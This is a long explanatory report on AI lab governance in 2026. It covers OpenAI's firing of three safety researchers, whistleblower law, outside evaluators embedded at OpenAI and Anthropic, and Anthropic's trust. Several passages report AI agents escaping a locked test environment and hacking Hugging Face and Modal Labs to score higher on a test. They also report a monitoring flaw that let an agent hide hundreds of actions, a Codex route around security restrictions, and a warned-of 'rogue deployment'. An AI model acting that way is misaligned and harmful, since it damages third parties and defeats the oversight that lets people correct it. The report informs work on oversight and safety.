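On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique had made Astra more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what followed.

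OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid more opaque designs, which was close to Balesni's work. METR had also hired him as a contractor to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack, which gave Korbak a reason to talk to him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

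The officers found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. California limits an employer's right to demand an employee's personal messages, but makes an exception for content reasonably relevant to a misconduct investigation, so the request was probably lawful. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, according to a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

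Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The deleted messages may also have been the best evidence of whether he or Balesni passed on anything confidential. An investigator could reasonably find their absence suspicious, but it can't prove a leak or rule one out. Sutskever had done something similar at OpenAI in 2023, when he sent his memo on Altman in a self-deleting email.

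### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI's first statement said only that the employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". After the employees published their letter, OpenAI's research leaders said the company had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The full text, published by Financial Express, does not describe the breach. OpenAI also said each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

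| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers | What no public evidence decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contacts | They broke clear policies; Signal was not an approved channel, though using it was not the only reason | Talking to outsiders was part of their jobs; Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it | What the messages said, and what the rules allowed at the time |
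| The leak to The Information | It has not publicly named them as the source | They were not the source and do not know who was | Who leaked |
| An executive's email | It had no problem with Wang's access itself | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | What OpenAI objects to, if not the access |
| A board-level memo | It has said nothing about this in public | OpenAI never raised it with them, and they think the allegation rests on a mistaken assumption | Which memo it was, and who shared it with whom |
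| Motive | It does not fire people for raising concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext | Why OpenAI acted |

The researchers have given many more details than OpenAI and have invited the company to put its concerns in writing. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds it telling that OpenAI gave each researcher a different, weak reason in meetings held at the same hour.

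That argument is less convincing than it sounds. A single leak investigation can turn up different violations by different people, and employers often hold such meetings at the same time because they fear that staff will warn each other or copy files. OpenAI's vagueness is harder to excuse, because it has accused three named people of a serious breach without telling the public what it alleges they did.

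The researchers' account also has gaps. On 8 October Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR and had given no details or other reasons. He later told the Journal that OpenAI had complained of "unsanctioned channels", and he and Balesni both said its leaders had cited the disappearing messages. These accounts can be reconciled, since Signal was one of the ways he communicated, but OpenAI's complaint is more specific in the later one.

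The letter also says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow them as they stood at the time. This defends his good faith more than it claims that every message complied. OpenAI calls the same policies clear. A dated copy of them would help settle the point, but neither side has published one.

### The letter to the safety committee

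The researchers published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to three bodies:

- the SSC, which can hold back a model;
- the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees who recommend safeguards to OpenAI's executives, who then decide;
- the Mission Advisory Council, which has no publicly known power over models or staff.

None of the three bodies is known to have any say over dismissals. The researchers argued that the way OpenAI had fired them still concerned these bodies, because frightened staff would stop reporting risks. The SSC was the most useful one to write to. Its chair, Kolter, is well placed to ask management what its investigators found.

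In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. They also asked the company to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and to forgo developments that would further reduce monitorability for as long as safety depends on it. They wanted an open culture between OpenAI's researchers and outside safety organisations, with clear rules on how staff may work with those organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back.

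An unnamed OpenAI research leader told staff on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Wang replied on X, "Let's see how that pans out."

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November, including METR, which the researchers had feared OpenAI would drop. Their fear that OpenAI would narrow the evaluators' access was closer to the truth. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen these arrangements,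 for which no standards exist yet.

OpenAI agreed that monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI", and pointed to its own research, but it did not promise to give up any particular design. On 29 October it said that, in a replay, its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitors are welcome, but the researchers wanted a limit on the kind of model OpenAI builds.

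In response to the third request, OpenAI repeated that it encourages debate and said that many of its researchers already work productively with outside groups. It is not known to have published general rules for such work, but its agreement with Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, covers employees who approach Apollo and are not on a pre-approved list. The agreement requires Apollo to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The rule is clear, but an employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to raise a concern with Apollo if OpenAI must be involved.

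By early December, neither the SSC nor the full board had publicly answered the letter or announced a review of the dismissals, though they may have looked into the matter privately. Christiano, probably the director best able to judge the technical argument about monitorability, has not commented on it publicly.

Members of Congress were quicker to respond. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives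 reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is right, raising concerns internally had already failed once on the subject that later brought in METR.

### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on how to control future AI far more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The firings followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked.

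Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarizes. He had refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023. He later wrote a memo about OpenAI's cybersecurity, which he considered terrible, and got no response. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the company admonished him for it. He says OpenAI then searched for a reason to fire him and settled on a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, which he says contained nothing confidential.

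OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disputed his description of its security. The company has not published evidence that would settle whether the document was sensitive.

OpenAI said that both Aschenbrenner and the three researchers in the 2026 case had mishandled information, although he wanted the company to guard its secrets better and they wanted it to let more outsiders in. Critics see a pattern. Another, more mundane explanation is that researchers who seek outside comments on safety work share more documents than most of their colleagues, so they have more chances to break a rule. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done and that his memo to the board was a large part of the reason he was fired. Zvi suggests that this openness made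 OpenAI look worse, which may be partly why it said so little in 2026.

Aschenbrenner's case bears directly on how useful a board seat is. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 depended on evidence that senior employees had gathered in secret. If staff believe they can be fired for sending a memo to a director, directors will hear mostly what executives choose to tell them. Balesni says he discussed his proposal on monitorability with a board member and a senior executive. Nobody has shown that this contributed to his dismissal, but the rumour about a board-level memo will make other employees wonder whether it did.

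### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered them little protection, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter, later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

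The signatories asked AI companies to make four promises. One was not to use contracts to stop former staff from criticising them over risks, or to punish critics by interfering with their equity. OpenAI had largely met this one before the letter appeared. In May 2024, after the news site Vox revealed that departing staff risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, OpenAI released most of them from such terms and said it would not take the equity back.

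They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California now requires an anonymous channel, but it is internal and does not send reports to an independent organisation.

The letter's third demand was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. OpenAI says it has such a culture. The posts by Korbak and Balesni are decent evidence that it did, but the dismissals have made people doubt that it still does.

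The last and most ambitious demand was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. OpenAI has not accepted this, which is understandable because each employee would decide for themselves when the other routes had failed.

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, shortly after its top safety executive resigned and the company effectively disbanded his team, The Irish Times (2024) reported. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were therefore appealing to a committee created at least partly because of earlier staff departures.

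### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in protest in early September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shocked him. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, which made it hard to accuse him of seeking money.

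Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than most internal memos could, including from lawmakers. Within days, Dario Amodei and Altman had both endorsed pacing. Other pressures, including the attack and the petition, were pushing them the same way, so it is impossible to say how much his resignation contributed.

Coxon chose when to leave and what to say about it, and nobody disputed his reasons. The three at OpenAI had spent months trying to change the company from inside, and when they addressed the public, they had to spend much of their letter defending their conduct. But by leaving, Coxon gave up whatever influence he had over Anthropic's daily decisions. Korbak could help METR with the report that had alarmed Coxon because he worked at OpenAI.

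Wiblin argues that staff pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort put into it, because AI companies fear losing the talent they need. Altman's return in 2023, after employees threatened to leave, shows that fear most clearly. OpenAI's employees made no comparable threat after the 2026 dismissals.

### What the law protects

California employers can fire most staff for any reason or none, unless the reason is unlawful. OpenAI therefore did not need to prove a leak to fire the researchers. To challenge the firings in court, the researchers would have to show that OpenAI fired them for something the law protects.

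The most relevant statute is SB 53, the California frontier AI law that also requires the anonymous channel. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes all three. It does not protect an engineer in another department who notices something alarming. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

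To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken another part of the act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. An employee who reported a similar attack could still be protected if they reasonably saw it as a sign of a much larger danger.

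The law protects a report to:

- California's attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who shares confidential information with METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or the press without the company's permission, because none of them is on its list of recipients. California's general whistleblower law mainly protects reports of legal violations to public bodies and people inside the company, so it doesn't cover these disclosures either. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher worried about an opaque new design could therefore share the details far more safely with a lawyer than with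 an outside safety expert, who would be more likely to understand them.

A memo to the board is arguably a report to people with authority over the employee, so Aschenbrenner might have a better case today. He would still have to connect weak cybersecurity to a catastrophic risk.

The three researchers' own defence makes it awkward for them to claim whistleblower protection, because whistleblower laws protect people who disclose things and they insist that they gave no confidential information to outsiders. Their best claim would probably rest on what they said internally. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, and that he believes this is why it fired him. If he could show that protected warnings contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for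 legitimate, independent reasons. Meeting that demanding standard would require OpenAI to reveal much of what it has kept private. None of the three is known to have sued.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has good reason to want reports from employees. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the security failures behind the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. In it, he says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI,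 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Employees who meet SB 53's conditions can lawfully tell Bonta about other incidents, even if their contracts forbid it.

### Fear among staff and the need for secrets

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he has a grievance, and no current employee is known to have confirmed it publicly. But employees who were afraid would be unlikely to say so under their own names, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against his account.

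The reasoning behind the claim is sound, though there is little evidence for it. People can follow a strict rule if they know what it is. OpenAI dismissed three prominent employees on the same afternoon without publicly explaining which acts it considered unacceptable, so their cautious colleagues will avoid anything that resembles their work. Much of that work consisted of talking to evaluators and to other labs' safety staff. Zvi argues that OpenAI can't repair the damage by announcing that it welcomes criticism, because it would say so whether or not it was true. He thinks it needs to show that critics keep their jobs, even when this requires some sacrifice from the company.

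OpenAI also has a real interest in secrecy. A competitor would need enormous computing power to reproduce Astra, but someone could describe the idea behind a new design in a short message, and foreign governments would want it as much as other companies would. Secrecy may also help safety. Pachocki worried that The Information's story could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The three researchers too saw harm in the leak, saying it had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

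OpenAI may have good legal reasons for saying little about former employees, and most people might think the undisclosed breach justified the dismissals if they knew what it was. Nobody outside the company can tell, and the directors the researchers wrote to are best placed to find out.

A lab can protect its designs and still tell staff clearly what they may share. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access to its systems. It told its own employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it excluded because of the high risk of leaks.

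## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company laptops and office space, but none has a vote there. This kind of role grew out of events in the summer of 2026, when the labs' staff began asking for a way to slow down and OpenAI lost control of some of its agents.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. At present,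 a company that stops training its next model has no good way to check that its competitors have stopped too.

The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator thezvi called it the most important open letter in years and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

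Those endorsements make the letter an unusual protest, since chief executives who sign it are hardly dissenting from their own management. The request went to Washington, so the companies did not have to give anything up, and the letter didn't ask for outside evaluators. But it made slowing down a respectable subject for executives when Altman was already shaken. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

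### METR investigates the Hugging Face attack

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On the day the letter came out, METR published guidance on what questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, what access it might need and how to share its findings, according to METR's *Updates*.

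People inside OpenAI argued about how far METR's investigation should go, Hindustan Times reported. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. It could also redact the published report, so some readers refused to call the result independent.

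In the report, published on 26 August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The report alarmed Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate. METR had no legal right to any of the records and no power over OpenAI, but its short, restricted inquiry changed the public argument more than anything OpenAI's directors are known to have done that summer.

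### Two promises and a negotiation

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies as a first step. He committed Anthropic to doing this and suggested METR as one possible evaluator. Altman promised to match the commitment.

Neither man had defined the role. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), told the Associated Press that it was "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means" (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). He asked whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Stosz now works at Transluce, which evaluates models for several labs, so he has a professional interest in the answer. The companies were setting their own terms and choosing their own evaluators, and Stosz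 pointed out that they were not asking for more oversight from CAISI, the public agency equipped to provide it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, was more suspicious. He saw the executives' talk as a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up since the summer.

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both bargained hard in private for significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared their trade secrets would leak. The labs had some reason to worry about METR's security. Attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

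On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

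The six METR employees can use internal tools and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The six work under enforceable agreements that wall them off from the rest of METR, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains, so they can't consult colleagues on other projects.

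METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

That last right lets readers tell whether a company removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. METR (2026) had already used it in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, where it assessed five redactions one by one. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted those labels, though it pointed out that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR suggested a fuller label for it. METR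 thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

Two months later, METR did disagree with Anthropic, on a much bigger question. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and METR (2026) wrote that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR published this review alongside an updated version five months before the October agreement, so it was willing to contradict Anthropic in public before it had desks there. It has since reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report.

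The exclusion of model architecture is the most serious gap. The researchers OpenAI fired were worried about new designs that let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and an evaluator who can't see the design has to infer the problem from the model's behaviour. METR can test whether a model's written reasoning still reveals what it is doing, but it would probably learn of a change only after Anthropic had spent a great deal of money building the model. Anthropic excludes architecture because of the risk of leaks, which is also a serious concern.

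METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is now in that tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish as freely as METR. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

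### OpenAI's pilot and its later agreements

OpenAI began a pilot with METR and Redwood Research on 21 July, the day it disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Each group sent one researcher for three weeks to examine the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour the company does not intend. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

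The two researchers found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. This is a serious weakness because a misbehaving agent could also remove the evidence. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it uses. METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

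OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary and did so. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what kinds of information had been removed, although METR could do so at Anthropic. They had agreed to these terms, and UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that they never meant the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. They expect future evaluations to be more open.

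This arrangement was reasonable for a first attempt. Attackers could exploit a detailed list of weaknesses in a monitoring system, and OpenAI learned about the weaknesses while it was still expanding the system. But the arrangement gave outsiders poor evidence, because they have to take OpenAI's word for the repairs.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors. The agreements made the arrangement more regular, but they still seem to fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

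### Who pays, who can stop it, who must listen

The table compares the two labs' arrangements with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social networks.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee; Redwood's terms are not public | Meta, through a trust it set up |
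| Who can end it | The terms for ending it are not public | It ended after three weeks; OpenAI controlled access throughout | Meta decides whether to add money, but can't take back what is in the trust |
| What the overseers may publish | Their own assessments, minus narrow redactions that they may criticise | A broad summary, minus redactions that they may not disclose on their own | Decisions, with reasons |
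| Who receives the findings | Anthropic and the public | OpenAI in full, the public in summary | Meta and the public |
| Who must act on them | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, as far as is known | Meta, on individual posts |

METR says it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It has other funding, including about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August. METR therefore avoids the usual conflict of an auditor who depends on the client's fee. But it still has a conflict of interest because it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, and a harsh report could lead the developer to refuse next time.

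So far the record is reassuring on that point. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than a month after METR published the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May. But both companies were under heavy public pressure at the time, and a lab might behave differently once it fades.

Any company taking part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw for any reason. METR sent the companies its draft to notify them, not to get their approval. The report, published in May, concluded that AI agents inside the labs plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The companies did not have to act on this finding, and METR had no way to make them. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked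 Hugging Face. Acting on the report might not have prevented the attack, but METR had identified roughly the right danger in time for the companies to respond.

### Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI's mathematicians

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of the Oversight Board, argued in July in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should copy the board's stronger features. They called for outside bodies that can make decisions binding on the company and publish their reasons. In their view, a company should not be able to take back such a body's funding, and its members should serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. The body should control its own membership and draw it from many parts of the world. When the body can only make recommendations, the company should have to reply in public.

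They describe their own institution favorably, but they give numbers. The Board has made more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them at least in part.

The comparison with AI is weaker than those figures suggest. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post, whereas a lab that holds back its best model could lose billions of dollars and its lead over a competitor. Meta has also kept major decisions for itself. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board could only criticise the changes afterwards. A lab would be much more likely to accept binding decisions on narrow questions, such as whether a safety test met its published standard, than on whether to release a model.

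OpenAI's advisory group on mathematics is much weaker, because it can only advise the company, which is free to ignore it. Its members are unpaid, so they have one less conflict of interest and can leave without losing income, but the company can't reasonably expect as much work from them. Mathematicians do have grievances that such a group could raise. The Associated Press reported accusations that an apparent breakthrough by a leading lab's AI used work stolen from mathematicians.

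### What the White House accord and the law add

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In principle, this fills the gap in METR's arrangements, because an auditor's findings could go to directors who can act on them. But the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. A company that already has a safety committee and a friendly evaluator may not have to change much.

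Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A developer that dislikes one audit won't be able to cancel the next, whereas it could under an arrangement like METR's. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

A legally required audit can still be weak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told Associated Press that AI safety testing has no universal standards, unlike finance or aviation. A financial auditor can refuse to sign accounts that break an accounting rule, but an AI auditor has few such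 rules to cite. Until someone writes them, much will depend on the auditor's willingness to object.

### Who was missing from the Mythos consultations

All these evaluators are technical specialists, and the labs picked them. Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras, who run a group that campaigns to hold AI companies accountable, had already criticised this kind of selection in the spring, in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (2026). After finding that its unreleased model Mythos could be dangerous in the hands of hackers, Anthropic had turned to 12 technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations to prepare defences. Scorah and Petras objected that it had brought in no labour union, civil society group or organisation that works on AI accountability.

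Anthropic's choice made sense for the immediate job. Microsoft, unlike a union, can repair Windows, and each extra organisation told about a serious flaw adds some risk of a leak. Scorah and Petras called the decision to warn others laudable and conceded that one could see it as a cybersecurity response to a cybersecurity problem. Their complaint is stronger about what happens afterwards. Decisions about whether to sell a model like Mythos, and how soon to release the next one, affect people whose jobs or elections it might disrupt, and those people have no evaluator of their own.

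The two writers partly blame their own field, which they describe as fragmented and underfunded. They want its funders to pool their money, and they want secure channels between worried employees and people who can use their information, such as state attorneys general. A union seat would not by itself solve the expertise problem, but a lab could let outside groups suggest questions for METR to investigate.

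### Access or a vote

The case for access starts with OpenAI's board in 2023, which had every legal power it needed but still relied on screenshots from an executive who later switched sides. An evaluator with a laptop and permission to talk to staff would have had a better chance of finding out whether OpenAI had followed its safety process. Evaluators can also publish what they find, while directors normally have to keep the company's secrets. And because evaluators don't owe the company a director's duty of loyalty, a lawyer can't tell them that a damaging finding breaches it.

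Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for the government. A bank can't send them home, and their agency can order it to change its practices, though most of what they find stays confidential. METR, by contrast, has wide freedom to publish but no power to order changes.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also criticized the comparison because there were too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have the six than none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

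Access that a company can withdraw is weak protection if the company has decided to behave badly, but it helps more if the company is careless or fooling itself, which is probably more common. A company also has more reason to keep an evaluator's access in place if the evaluator is free to talk about losing it. Anthropic has told investors that it will host evaluators whatever other labs do, and ending METR's access soon after would be hard to explain to them. OpenAI faced less of this pressure in its pilot, because the evaluators could not independently tell the public what it had redacted.

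On balance, outside evaluators' access has been more useful than a single board vote. METR has publicly reported several specific problems in a year, and no director of either company is known to have done the same. But evaluators can't stop a release, so their access would be far more useful if their findings went straight to people who can. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has that power, but it is not publicly known whether its members have read the 61-page report.

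## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors, and founders who hold the other votes

Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose most of the directors who could act on METR's findings. Anthropic set up this arrangement in 2023, about three years after its founders left OpenAI. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, the founders kept a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote.

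### Leaving OpenAI in 2020

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela was its vice-president of safety and policy. They quit in 2020 with five colleagues, and the seven founded Anthropic in February 2021. They left over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

None of Anthropic's founders had ever had a vote on OpenAI's board, and Altman stayed in charge after they left. But OpenAI lost several senior researchers and gained a competitor that could present itself as the more careful company. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Amodei turned down.

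Few dissenters can do what these seven did, because they left together, had most of the skills a new lab needed, and had investors willing to pay for their computing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned alone from Anthropic in 2026, got a lot of attention but had no comparable alternative to offer.

### How the trust works

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It said it did so because this legal form makes directors directly accountable only to shareholders. The founders wanted someone other than investors to be able to choose and remove directors.

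The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a goal instead, in this case the benefit of humanity, so its founding documents have to say who can enforce it. Three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust agreement gives this power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

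The trustees' duty also includes profit. They must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trustee who tried to stop all commercial work would probably exceed that duty.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Sitting trustees now choose new ones, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, which are meant to make them reassess one another regularly. They can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their task, but the company can refuse if answering would expose customers' confidential data or require work plainly out of proportion to the benefit. They also receive advance notice of certain major board decisions.

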